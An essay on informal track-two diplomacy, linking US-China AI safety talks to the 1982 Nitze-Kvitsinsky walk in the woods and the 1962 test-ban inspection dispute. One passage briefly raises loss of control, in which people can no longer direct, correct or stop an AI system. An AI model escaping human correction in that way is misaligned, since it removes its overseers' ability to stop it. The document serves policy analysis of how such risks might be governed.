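# Informal talks on international AI safety agreements, and what governments do with the terms

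## What are informal talks, and what can they commit a state to?

In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their governments' first official dialogue on artificial intelligence. At the same time, another group of Americans and Chinese was discussing it in more depth in Thailand, outside official channels. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described them as influential experts with close government ties, and their meeting as one in a continuing series. The participants had no authority from either government, so nothing they agreed could bind either one.

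Informal talks are private meetings in which people from rival states look for terms that both governments could accept, although nobody present has the power to accept them on a government's behalf. The envoys who met in Geneva did have that power, but their meeting went badly. Ryan Hass, a former US official who now takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, called it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome.

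### Who is in the room, and on whose authority

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks", most of which can be told apart by who takes part and on whose authority they speak.

| Kind of talks | Who is in the room | On whose authority |
|---|---|---|
| Track one | Officials, or private citizens whom a government has appointed | Their governments', under instructions |
| Track 1.5 | Serving officials together with non-officials | Their own; the officials usually attend in a private capacity |
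| Track two | Experts and former officials | Their own |
| Exploratory talks | Serving negotiators | Their governments' for the official talks, but only their own for the terms they test |
| Back channel | A few trusted envoys | The leaders', in secret from most of their own officials |

"Informal talks" is the umbrella term for track 1.5, track two and exploratory talks.

When participants' job titles don't settle which track a talk belongs to, the answer depends on whether they have authority to speak for a government. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), includes in track one the work of private citizens whom a government appoints to mediate on its behalf, such as former president Jimmy Carter. In track 1.5, serving officials attend but speak only for themselves. Jennifer Staats of USIP says this lets them go beyond their talking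 points, try out a policy idea as a "trial balloon" before it enters the official process, and keep a conversation going if track one breaks down. She also thinks that keeping officials out altogether can make a discussion franker, and so more likely to get past an impasse.

In practice, the line between track 1.5 and track two is unclear. Fraser (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy*, classes both officials acting in a private capacity and non-officials who come with something close to instructions from home as track 1.5. An outsider can hardly tell whether a professor has such instructions, especially in talks with China, where the universities and institutes that send experts are often state institutions.

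"Back channel" causes more confusion, because USIP and many journalists use the phrase loosely for track 1.5 and track two. Strictly, it means a secret line between leaderships that the leaders themselves have authorised. Whoever uses it speaks for a leader, which a participant in track two cannot do. Talks can be secret without meeting this definition. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere quietly met Chinese experts in Geneva. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, relaying the Financial Times, called this a secret channel of diplomacy and added that governments knew of it. But company scientists do not speak for heads of state, so the meetings were much closer to track two.

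The best-known "walk in the woods" was an exploratory talk, so it was not track two in the strict sense either. Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, who took the walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva in 1982, were leading the American and Soviet delegations to official talks on medium-range missiles. They tested a compromise that went beyond their instructions, and both governments then rejected it.

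Nitze's talks are still worth studying alongside meetings of professors because in both, individuals work out terms that their governments have not authorised, and then have to persuade people who were not there. The comparison is limited because Nitze knew his government's position in detail and could report straight to Washington, while an academic may have to guess the position and find someone willing to listen. However, a government can disown an academic much more easily than its own chief negotiator.

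### Where the term comes from

Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the term "track two diplomacy" while attending meetings hosted by the Esalen Institute, a retreat in California, according to Esalen's *Track Two*. The phrase first appeared in print in the winter of 1981–82, in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article Montville wrote with the psychiatrist William Davidson for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Track one was official diplomacy, and track two was unofficial attempts to settle a dispute.

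The reasoning behind it was psychological. Montville recalls twenty-five years later, in *Track Two Diplomacy*, that most of the article dealt with violent conflict and its roots in injuries to a people's idea of itself. Leaders have to posture because their publics expect it. People who hold no office are freer, and Davidson and Montville assumed that they could ease a conflict by appealing to the other side's good will and reasonableness. They argued that good will could not replace official diplomacy, with its threat of force in the background, and that each track needed the other.

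Montville's essay of 1987, "The Arrow and the Olive Branch", gave the idea a more practical form. Track two would help official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, free of the demands of formal bargaining. It would also work on public opinion, so that leaders could more safely take risks for peace. (The definition that later writers like to quote, which begins "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", differs from the wording that Montville himself quotes from the original article. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, dates it to 1981; Fraser cites it to a text of 1991.)

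Montville was also arguing against many of his colleagues, who, Jones writes, thought unofficial dialogues were irrelevant at best and a nuisance at worst. American law has reflected a similar suspicion since 1799, when Congress passed the Logan Act after a private citizen, Dr Logan, went to Paris to discuss relations with the French government. Under the act, any citizen who, without authority, deals with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States can face a fine or up to three years in prison. Jones regrets that the word "diplomacy" became part of the term, since only people who officially represent their countries are diplomats, but he concedes that the phrase has stuck.

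### Deniability

George Shultz, US Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, was one of the officials wary of unofficial initiatives. He worried that they would get in the way of official efforts and confuse others about where his government stood. In *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he recalls that more than once he had his department tell a foreign government "in no uncertain terms" that the United States had nothing to do with one. After leaving office, he joined some of these discussions and came to value them as a way to explore "without committing anyone to anything".

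Shultz's disavowals and his later praise both rest on deniability. A government can truthfully say that it did not take part and is not bound by the result. R. David Edelman has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He told Brookings that such talks explore ideas, not policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" over what comes out. They can use part of it or none of it. Edelman, who has served in government, adds that governments may want to consider the results because officials rarely have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and have to rely on people who do.

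Governments can also deliberately use the deniability of informal talks. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council after Beijing cut off talks between the two militaries in 2022, in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report of September 2026, she says her side floated ideas in track two dialogues about the level and topics of resumed contacts, then returned to formal channels to negotiate. Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to restore the contacts at their summit in California in 2023. Her account comes from one side only, and it shows track two helping a government that already wanted an agreement, which is a different task from persuading a reluctant one.

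Informal talks carry less weight because governments can disown what is said in them. A Chinese expert who hears an American colleague call a term acceptable has no assurance that the US government would accept it, and the US government can say that it never made the offer. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes part in unofficial US-China talks on economics that include AI. He told KPBS that such talks can help each side understand the other's views and gain time, but that they need some support from both governments to work.

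### What binds a state and what does not

Officials can agree more formally by accepting a text *ad referendum*, which means subject to approval by their governments. Until that approval comes, neither state has taken on the obligations in the text. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the standard statement of the rules, allows a representative to sign a treaty this way, and the signature becomes a full one if the state confirms it. Under the convention, a treaty-making act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

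Track two participants cannot agree ad referendum in this sense, because they have no mandate to negotiate. They can only submit a text and hope that governments accept it. Nitze and Kvitsinsky were somewhere in between. They had a mandate to negotiate, but it did not cover the terms they worked out.

A state may eventually make a treaty, a non-binding political commitment, or no commitment at all. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. It often needs ratification at home, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A non-binding political commitment is a promise by governments or leaders, typically made in a joint statement, that creates no legal duty. Leaders can make one quickly, and a state that breaks it loses trust and damages its reputation.

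During Xi's visit to Washington in 2015, the US and Chinese governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a September 2026 assessment by former US diplomat Kimmel, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A treaty with the same wording would have had the same problem, because making a promise legally binding does not make it checkable.

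Track two talks can by themselves produce a joint recommendation, which expresses the view of its signatories and commits no state. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a set of limits for AI development and presented them the next day to senior Chinese officials. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation close to the organisers, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but China made no promises.

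### What an AI safety arrangement might contain

Proposals range from incident channels to a halt in AI development. An incident channel is a standing line that one government can use to alert another to a serious AI event. US officials proposed a notification system of roughly this kind to China in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. States could also share methods for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, and agree on red lines, which are AI capabilities or behaviours that neither side may permit. The most ambitious proposals would limit the training of new models. Kimmel discusses one, called Plan A, that envisages declarations of computing power and a pause in training by 2029. Each side would need a way to verify that the other was keeping to these limits, and Kimmel doubts that China wants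 to offer the necessary transparency while it is trying to catch up.

Several of these ideas address the same fear, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a New York Times report that Portside reposted, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield asked "who are you going to call?" if someone detected models that were starting to improve themselves autonomously.

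Experts can discuss some of these topics more freely than others. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that a technical exchange about safety may also teach a rival how to build more capable systems, or reveal how advanced one's own country is. Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful. Their list of lower-risk topics therefore mostly covers company safety practices, national regulation, red lines and testing frameworks, and includes only selected technical methods.

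The United States and China dominate the subject because they make the world's most powerful models, with China seen as slightly behind. Guest and Williams also point to the strained relations between the two, which mean that any cooperation safety requires will take more effort there than elsewhere. Singer (2026), who convenes track two dialogues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that a global conversation on AI needs these two countries to lay the foundation. Many other governments would prefer a single international body, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear programmes. Edelman told Brookings that he doubts such a body could keep pace with the technology. He added that any deal between states is complicated because private companies, with much help from academia, invented AI, and no state has a monopoly on it.

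### From the meeting room to the capital

Terms that begin in informal talks must pass through three stages. First, someone has to find wording that people on both sides can defend to their own governments. Second, the participants have to take the terms back to their governments. Practitioners call this passage into official policy "transfer", and Rosarie Tucci of USIP says it can happen through confidential briefings and memos or, more publicly, through speeches and newspaper articles. The third stage is national review, in which ministries, security agencies, leaders and sometimes legislatures decide whether to adopt the terms whole, scale them back, rewrite them or refuse them.

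## What did Nitze and Kvitsinsky agree in 1982, and why did both capitals refuse it?

By 1982 the Soviet Union had spent several years deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the United States. Time's *A New Numbers Game* reported that it had a range of 3,000 miles and carried three warheads, each able to strike a separate target. It was mobile, which made it hard to find and count. The older Soviet missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, each carried one large warhead.

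The Soviet missiles threatened Europe but not the United States, which raised the question of whether an American president would risk his own cities by responding to them. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, argued in October 1977 that US-Soviet talks on long-range weapons had already made the American pledge to defend Europe less credible. In December 1979 NATO responded with what became known as the dual-track decision. NATO would offer to negotiate over the Soviet missiles, and from 1983 it would deploy new American ones in Western Europe. The Congressional Research Service (1983) listed the planned force as 572 single-warhead missiles, of which 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles.

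Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II more than the cruise missile. Cruise missiles flew low to avoid radar but were slow, while a Pershing II fired from West Germany could hit a target 1,000 miles away in eight minutes. Thomas Graham, a lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency who served on Nitze's delegation, told ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, that the Soviets saw it as a "decapitation weapon", meant to kill a country's leadership before it could react. Published American figures put Moscow out of its range, but this evidently did not reassure the Soviets. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Lifflander (2012), in *Q&A*, that it had been "like holding a gun to our head".

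Each side thought it was responding to a threat from the other. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that NATO leaders hoped the 1979 decision would roll back the Soviet missiles, while Soviet leaders saw it as an escalation.

### Why the official talks were stuck

Talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. Twelve days earlier, President Reagan had announced the American position, the "zero option". The United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s.

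The idea began in Europe and at first applied to missiles that threatened Europe. According to Time, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, extended it to the SS-20s in Asia, arguing that a mobile missile could always move west. Secretary of State Alexander Haig and his aide Richard Burt wanted a smaller bargain, in which the Soviets would keep some SS-20s and NATO would deploy enough missiles to match their warheads. Perle won after months of argument.

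Some of the zero option's backers expected the Soviets to turn it down. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the National Security Council in October 1981 that they "will certainly reject" it, and that the United States would look good either way. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes the meeting record. On the day of Reagan's speech, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told Nitze over lunch that he could not believe the president was serious. His disbelief was understandable, because the Soviets would have to destroy missiles they had already built, while the United States would give up missiles it had not yet deployed in Europe. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared this to offering "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds".

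The Soviet counter-proposal was equally hard for Americans to accept. The Soviets claimed that the two sides were already roughly equal, with about 1,000 medium-range missiles and aircraft each. Under their proposal, both sides would freeze their forces, then cut them to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990, as Time reported. The freeze alone would have blocked the deployment of every Pershing II and cruise missile. The Soviets also counted British and French nuclear weapons in the American total. Reagan's government refused to count them because Britain and France controlled those forces themselves and were not party to the talks.

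Soviet negotiators had little reason to hurry. Several of the governments that had agreed to take the missiles faced elections before the deployment date, and large protest movements opposed them. If one government fell or backed out, the Soviets might get what they wanted without conceding anything. Perle and his allies were also content to wait, because they preferred no agreement to one that left any SS-20s in place.

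Nitze was more worried about time. He was 75, had long warned that the Soviets were ahead in nuclear arms, and had little faith in the zero option except as an opening bid. He feared that public pressure would break the allies' will before the missiles arrived, leaving him with nothing to trade. On 12 June 1982, about half a million people attended a rally in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

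Nitze's instructions gave him little room to negotiate. Peter Swiers, a State Department official at the time, told ADST that under the original version, the delegation was to present the zero option, thank the Soviets if they refused, and go home. Someone added a phrase that the Americans would also listen to the Soviets. Nitze later cited broader authority from the president to "explore with my opposite number any possibility of significant movement". He could fairly claim permission to explore, but he did not have permission to write down a compromise that dropped the president's main demand.

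### The walk

Nitze prepared four papers without clearing any of them with the White House or the State Department, then arranged to see Yuli Kvitsinsky, his Soviet counterpart, alone. Time dates the meeting to the afternoon of 16 July 1982, at a mountainside restaurant, while the biography dates their walk to 17 July. The two men had been meeting twice a week for more than eight months and knew each other well. This was their last informal meeting before a two-month recess, so both could soon go home and consult their governments.

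As they walked, they agreed that they needed to make progress. Nitze took out paper A, which argued for settling everything in one package instead of point by point. They then sat down on a pile of felled trees at the roadside and he showed Kvitsinsky the other three:

- Paper B listed six presumptions, beginning with the Soviet refusal to accept zero on both sides.
- Paper C set out possible concessions to concerns that the Soviets had already stated.
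- Paper D listed fifteen elements of a possible compromise.

This order made it easier to trade. If Kvitsinsky accepted the presumptions about what each capital would never agree to, the two men could set aside the official positions and discuss what was left. A package also protected each of them from giving something away early, because a Soviet cut in SS-20s counted only if the Americans gave up the Pershing II, and vice versa. Kvitsinsky read the papers carefully and commented on them before his driver came back. The surviving accounts give much less detail about his amendments than about Nitze's drafts, so it is hard to tell how much of the final package was his.

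If the paper had been known as an American offer, the Soviets would have concluded that Reagan was ready to abandon zero. Later accounts describe it as a joint exploratory package for both governments to consider, so it was neither side's proposal and either government could disown it. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987* (1987), Nitze explained the method while discussing an earlier negotiation. One person from each side looks informally for a compromise, without giving away his own side's position, and both governments can then agree to what they find. He added that whoever does this must really understand the problem. Nitze did understand it, but he had no assurance that Reagan wanted a compromise.

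### The terms

Published accounts usually give the numbers below for the package. A launcher is the vehicle that carries and fires the missiles. An American cruise-missile launcher held four missiles with one warhead each, and a Soviet launcher held one SS-20 with three warheads.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before the package | 572 single-warhead missiles planned for Europe, none yet deployed | About 200 SS-20s west of the Urals, with 600 warheads |
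| Launchers allowed in Europe | 75 | 75 |
| Warheads per launcher | 4 | 3 |
| Warheads on those launchers | 300 | 225 |
| Pershing II | None | Not applicable |
| SS-20 launchers in Asia | Not applicable | 90, with 270 warheads |
| Medium-range aircraft in Europe | 150 | 150 |

The United States would have had 75 more missile warheads in Europe than the Soviet Union, but all the American warheads would have been on slow cruise missiles. It would have deployed 272 fewer missiles than NATO had planned, giving up the 108 Pershing IIs and 164 of the cruise missiles. The Soviets would have removed about 125 SS-20s, carrying 375 warheads, from the European side of the Urals. That estimate is based on the total of about 200 missiles there that William Casey, the director of central intelligence, gave Reagan in November 1982.

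Including the SS-20s in Asia, the Soviets would have kept 165 launchers with 495 warheads, against 300 American warheads. Perle's objection that a mobile missile can move west would still have applied. The package addressed this by capping the number of missiles in Asia, but it did not remove them.

Each negotiator had gone beyond his government's public position. Kvitsinsky had considered accepting new American missiles in Europe, which the Soviet position ruled out altogether. Nitze had given up both the zero option and the Pershing II. To soften the loss of the Pershing II, he wanted to allow a limited number of older, shorter-range Pershing 1a missiles to be upgraded to a new version, the 1b. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported that he thought the Pershing II was well worth giving up if the Soviets reduced their SS-20s and accepted cruise missiles. Other American missiles already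 covered the targets it could hit.

These numbers are uncertain. Reagan's written decision on the package does not include them, and Graham, who was on the delegation, remembered the deal differently when he spoke to ADST in 2001. He recalled equal numbers of SS-20s and cruise missiles, perhaps with all 464 cruise missiles in place. But his memory for weapons is not reliable, since he also said the Pershing II had three warheads when it had one. Accounts also differ on the British and French forces. According to the biography, paper B included a presumption that the United States would consider counting them or compensating for them. Graham says the deal left them out, which would have been a large Soviet concession.

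### The review in Washington

Nitze telephoned his immediate superior, Eugene Rostow, the director of the arms control agency, on Sunday 18 July. He briefed his delegation the next day and flew to Washington on Tuesday. On 27 July he went through the papers with William Clark, the national security adviser, and Richard Boverie, who handled arms control on Clark's staff.

Boverie's memo to Clark two days later sets out the case against Nitze from inside the White House. Boverie granted that the ideas could form the basis for an early agreement if the president made a political decision to drop his existing guidance. But he objected that Nitze had "gone far beyond his instructions", and that others might follow his example in bypassing settled policy. By discussing a compromise at all, Nitze might also have weakened the zero option, since the Soviets now knew that the chief American negotiator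 did not think it would succeed. If the story leaked, allies who had defended the zero option in public could accuse Washington of double-dealing. Most of these objections concern Nitze's conduct and would have applied to almost any terms he brought back.

Accounts of what happened next rely a good deal on memory. Burr and Wampler (2004) noted in *The Master of the Game* that the American record was still classified more than twenty years later. By Graham's account, hardly anyone knew of the proposal at first apart from Rostow and General Bill Burns, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the delegation. The Chiefs initially favoured it, and Reagan was "positively inclined" when he first heard it. Weinberger said little except that the Chiefs were for it.

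Perle had been out of town. When he learned of the proposal, he called Weinberger and told him to ask for another meeting, and Weinberger came to it ready to attack the proposal. Reagan then turned it down and told Nitze to tell the Soviets that the president was "one tough son of a bitch". At a separate meeting of some 25 or 30 officials, Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver". Graham admired Nitze and thought the deal "brilliant", so his account is sympathetic to the losing side. But Time also reported in 1983 that Perle urged Weinberger to fight the compromise, and that Weinberger persuaded the president that he could not sacrifice the Pershing II.

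The refusal reflected more than Perle's opposition. Swiers, who distrusted Perle's motives on arms control, also opposed the deal, and the State Department sent him to tell Nitze that the department would not support it. He gave ADST two reasons.

One was verification. To check a limit of 75 mobile launchers, an inspector has to know how many exist, whether factories are still making them and whether any are hidden. Under a total ban, a single sighting proves a violation. The Soviets would also have had trouble counting American cruise missiles, which are easy to conceal.

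Swiers's other reason was that he thought Washington could not abandon its allies a second time. President Carter had talked Schmidt into reluctantly backing the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill people with radiation, and had then reversed himself, leaving Schmidt politically exposed. Washington had since asked the same allied governments to commit themselves to the zero option.

Reagan made his formal decision on 15 September, two days after a National Security Council meeting. The White House's *Private INF Exchange* (1982), a one-page secret directive, ordered officials to keep pressing for zero. It gave two main reasons: zero was the best way to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict and ensure effective verification, and the United States could not accept a deal in which the Soviets kept fast ballistic missiles while it gave up the Pershing II and retained only slower cruise missiles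 and shorter-range ballistic ones. Reagan was comparing how quickly the weapons would arrive, so the comparison of 300 warheads with 225 did not persuade him.

Graham remembers a flat rejection, but in this directive Reagan refused Nitze's terms while allowing for some other exchange. He ordered officials to keep the private channel open. If the Soviets replied through it and still opposed the zero option, American officials were to ask them for alternatives that would reduce both sides' missile forces fairly.

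### What is known about Moscow

The Soviet review is far less well documented, and most of what Western sources report about it is American inference. Kvitsinsky took the package home, and *Time* reported that the Kremlin rejected it too. The magazine guessed that Soviet leaders expected to keep the new American missiles out of Europe entirely if they waited. An American government paper, the Reagan Library's *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (1983), similarly judged that the Soviet aim was to stop the deployment altogether, and that delaying or shrinking it would not be enough.

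It is also unclear which government refused first. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel American talks on long-range weapons and disliked Nitze's plan, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets turned it down before the United States did. Yet in his directive of 15 September, Reagan still treated a Soviet response as a possibility. Perhaps Soviet leaders had decided by then without telling Washington. Graham remembers that neither Nitze nor Kvitsinsky raised the deal again when the talks resumed. The order matters because, if the Soviets refused independently, American approval would not have saved the deal.

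The best evidence about Soviet intentions comes from the following year, when Kvitsinsky made proposals under instructions from his government.

### The Botanic Garden, 1983

The walk stayed secret for about six months. In January 1983 Clark dismissed Rostow, and the *New York Times* published details of the walk, citing it as one reason for the dismissal. Nitze kept his job. In March Reagan himself decided to offer an interim agreement that would allow both sides equal numbers of warheads on these missiles worldwide, while keeping zero as the final goal. The biography treats this as Nitze's approach becoming American policy, which is true of accepting a number above zero. But Reagan offered only to reduce the planned Pershing II force, and giving it up entirely had been the main American concession during the walk.

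On 26 October Kvitsinsky and his wife came to dinner at Nitze's apartment in Geneva. Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Leonid Brezhnev as Soviet leader in November 1982, had just offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 243 to about 140 if NATO cancelled all its missiles. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, Kvitsinsky suggested that the United States propose "equal reductions" instead, which would have much the same result. The United States would give up its 572 planned warheads, and the Soviets would remove 572 of theirs.

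Kvitsinsky said that this cut of 572 warheads would leave only 120 SS-20s. His figure works if the older missiles count as well. The 243 SS-20s carried 729 warheads, so taking all 572 from them would leave 157, enough for about 52 missiles. To end with 120 SS-20s, and so 360 warheads, the Soviets must have started from 932. The other 200 or so warheads were presumably on the single-warhead SS-4s and SS-5s, so Kvitsinsky was partly offering to scrap old missiles.

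At a reception a few days later, Nitze asked whether the reduction could be 472, which would leave the United States 100 weapons. "No," Kvitsinsky answered. "It is 572 or nothing."

Late on 12 November Kvitsinsky telephoned Nitze at home and asked to see him the next day. They met in Geneva's Botanic Garden. This time Kvitsinsky said explicitly that he was speaking under instructions. If the American government proposed equal reductions of 572, his government would accept and would set aside the British and French forces for the time being. Nitze agreed to report the idea but warned him that Washington would not present a Soviet proposal as its own.

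Nitze had also foreseen that if the Soviets leaked the conversation as his idea and Washington then refused it, Europeans would conclude that the Americans had disowned their negotiator again. He advised his government to tell the allies at once, and on 15 November it did. The next day he received instructions to reject the offer. The day after that, Soviet ambassadors in five West European capitals delivered letters that presented the scheme as Nitze's proposal and left out the Soviet concession on British and French weapons.

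On 19 November Nitze confronted Kvitsinsky, who insisted that the proposal had been American. Time magazine could not establish whether Kvitsinsky had tried to save the talks and been disowned, or had taken part in a trick to divide the allies before the West German parliament voted on the missiles. The vague authorship that had protected both men in 1982 made the manoeuvre possible, because nobody outside the conversation could check who had proposed what, and many Europeans already knew that Nitze had once gone beyond his instructions. Nitze's warning to the allies was sensible, but it worked only because he sent it before the letters arrived.

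The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet delegation walked out the following day. The United States began to deploy its missiles. By then, according to Nitze's figures, the Soviet SS-20 force had grown from 140 missiles in 1979 to 360. The two governments did not resume talks until March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power.

### Did the refusals lose a good deal or make way for a better one?

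In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned the whole class of missiles. ADST gives the totals as 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. The agreed limit was zero, which Weinberger had expected the Soviets to reject, and it applied in Asia as well as Europe. The National Security Archive (2019) says the treaty "broke new ground" in verification. It lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

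Rowny thought the treaty vindicated the refusal. He argued that if the United States had given up the Pershing II in 1982, it would never have got a satisfactory agreement. The treaty's terms were plainly better for the United States than Nitze's, since the 1982 package would have let the Soviets keep 165 SS-20s and the treaty left them none. Gorbachev's words give Rowny some support. He told Lifflander that he regretted the SS-20 deployment and that it had brought the danger of the Pershing II on his country. A leader who thinks this way has a reason to trade the SS-20s for the removal of the Pershing IIs, which he could do only if the Pershing IIs had been deployed.

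But the Pershing IIs arrived in November 1983, and the Soviets responded immediately by leaving the talks. That pressure led to a treaty only under Gorbachev. Brezhnev had died two months after Reagan's directive, and two more Soviet leaders died before Gorbachev took over. Documents published by the National Security Archive show the Soviet side in 1987 making most of the proposals for still deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections, which is hard to imagine from the government that had told Nitze "572 or nothing". Even Perle, who had more reason than anyone to credit the zero option, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH in 1988 that the Soviets first bargained on the basis of zero at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, and did so to restrain Reagan's missile-defence programme. Reagan announced that programme six months after he refused Nitze's terms, so neither it nor Gorbachev could have influenced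 the decision of September 1982.

The opposite view is that the two governments rejected a workable deal. Graham thought the package would have "settled the whole thing right then on very favorable terms to us". The early support of the Joint Chiefs suggests that it was militarily tolerable, and some allies would have welcomed a more flexible American approach. In early 1983 an aide to Helmut Kohl, Schmidt's successor, told Time that Kohl would be "delighted" by one. A limit in 1982 would also have stopped the growth of the SS-20 force and might have avoided more than a year without talks.

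This view assumes that the Soviet government would have accepted the package, and there is little sign of that. In October 1983 Kvitsinsky refused to let the United States keep 100 missiles in Europe, when the 1982 package would have allowed it 300. Soviet leaders may have been more flexible a year earlier, before Andropov took over and before the protests in Western Europe reached their height, but nobody has produced a Soviet document that shows it. The walk showed that two well-informed negotiators could draft terms that each thought worth taking back to his government. On the present evidence, if Washington had approved the package, Moscow would probably have refused it or, at best, bargained for a smaller American force.

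It is unclear whether a signed compromise would have blocked the later ban. Rowny assumed that it would, because the Soviets would have had no Pershing IIs left to worry about. But Gorbachev might have wanted deep cuts anyway, to help the missile-defence talks or to save money, and there would still have been 300 cruise missiles left to bargain over. The refusal kept the larger bargain available but meant five more years of risk, and it succeeded through a change of leadership that the people who refused did not foresee.

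## What became of other arms control terms explored informally?

The 1982 compromise failed because two governments rejected it. Twenty years earlier, the same two governments had both been willing to consider an idea that came out of private talks, but they still failed to reach the agreement they said they wanted. This was partly because they had different understandings of what American officials had said in private.

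### Three inspections or eight?

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the air, under water or in space were fairly easy to detect from abroad. Underground tests were harder to detect because they could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Western governments therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year, but Soviet leaders regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

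The argument soon came down to how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviets first named a figure, three, on 26 July 1960, when the Americans wanted 20, according to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966). By November 1961 the Soviets had withdrawn that offer, complaining of "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

On 15 August 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean invited Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, to his hotel room in Geneva for an informal talk. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, came too. Kuznetsov told them that the problem was entirely political and that his government would not accept any compulsory inspections. Wiesner offered to send scientists to Moscow to explain the statistics of random sampling, but Kuznetsov declined. The Americans cabled home, in the State Department's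 *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, that they were now "sure that there is no misunderstanding of position in either direction". They were probably right, since Kuznetsov had refused everything and there were no numbers for either side to misunderstand.

Three weeks later, scientists offered a way around the refusal. They were meeting at one of the Pugwash conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957 to discuss the dangers of modern weapons. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) describes two of these conferences, held in England in the summer of 1962. At the second, in London from 3 to 7 September, participants discussed what became known as the "black box", a sealed, unstaffed seismic station. Governments would place these boxes in earthquake zones, where the recordings would help to tell earthquakes from explosions, leaving fewer suspicious tremors to inspect.

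It is unclear whose idea this was. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. Kennedy later told Khrushchev that American officials had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, and British Pugwash (2025) attributes it to US and Russian scientists.

Khrushchev accepted the idea in a letter to Kennedy on 28 September. He offered two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear state and noted that prominent American scientists at the conference had approved of them. "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement," he wrote, and he thought the governments could now move quickly. Soviet scientists could hardly have endorsed such a plan abroad without permission, so he may have assumed that the Americans had permission too.

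In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy replied that the suggestions were interesting but that he interpreted them differently. His own scientists wanted many more than two or three stations. They also thought the recordings would leave some tremors unexplained, so a "modest number" of inspections, which Kennedy did not specify, would still be necessary.

American officials then discussed numbers in private. Dean met Kuznetsov again in New York on 30 October, just after the Cuban missile crisis, and Kuznetsov left believing that two to four inspections a year would satisfy the United States. Wiesner was also talking to Soviet contacts, including the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, who is usually named as the other source of the misunderstanding. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* instead names a Soviet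 contact called Zhukov. In it, Dean Rusk records what the magazine editor Norman Cousins told him after a visit to Moscow. Zhukov had told Cousins that Wiesner himself had called two or three inspections enough.

On 19 December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and three unmanned stations, evidently thinking that he was meeting the American terms. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that there had been "some misunderstanding". Dean had assured him that the only number he had mentioned to Kuznetsov was between eight and ten, a large concession from the earlier American demand of 12 to 20. Kennedy also objected to Khrushchev's sites for the stations because they lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. He dismissed the agreement reached at Pugwash, writing that the American scientists who had signed it were speaking as individuals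 and that none of them was a seismologist.

| When | Inspections a year sought by the United States | Inspections a year offered by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | No number given in the private talk | None that were compulsory |
| Autumn 1962, as Moscow understood it | 2 to 4 | No new offer |
| Autumn 1962, as Dean reported it | 8 to 10 | No new offer |
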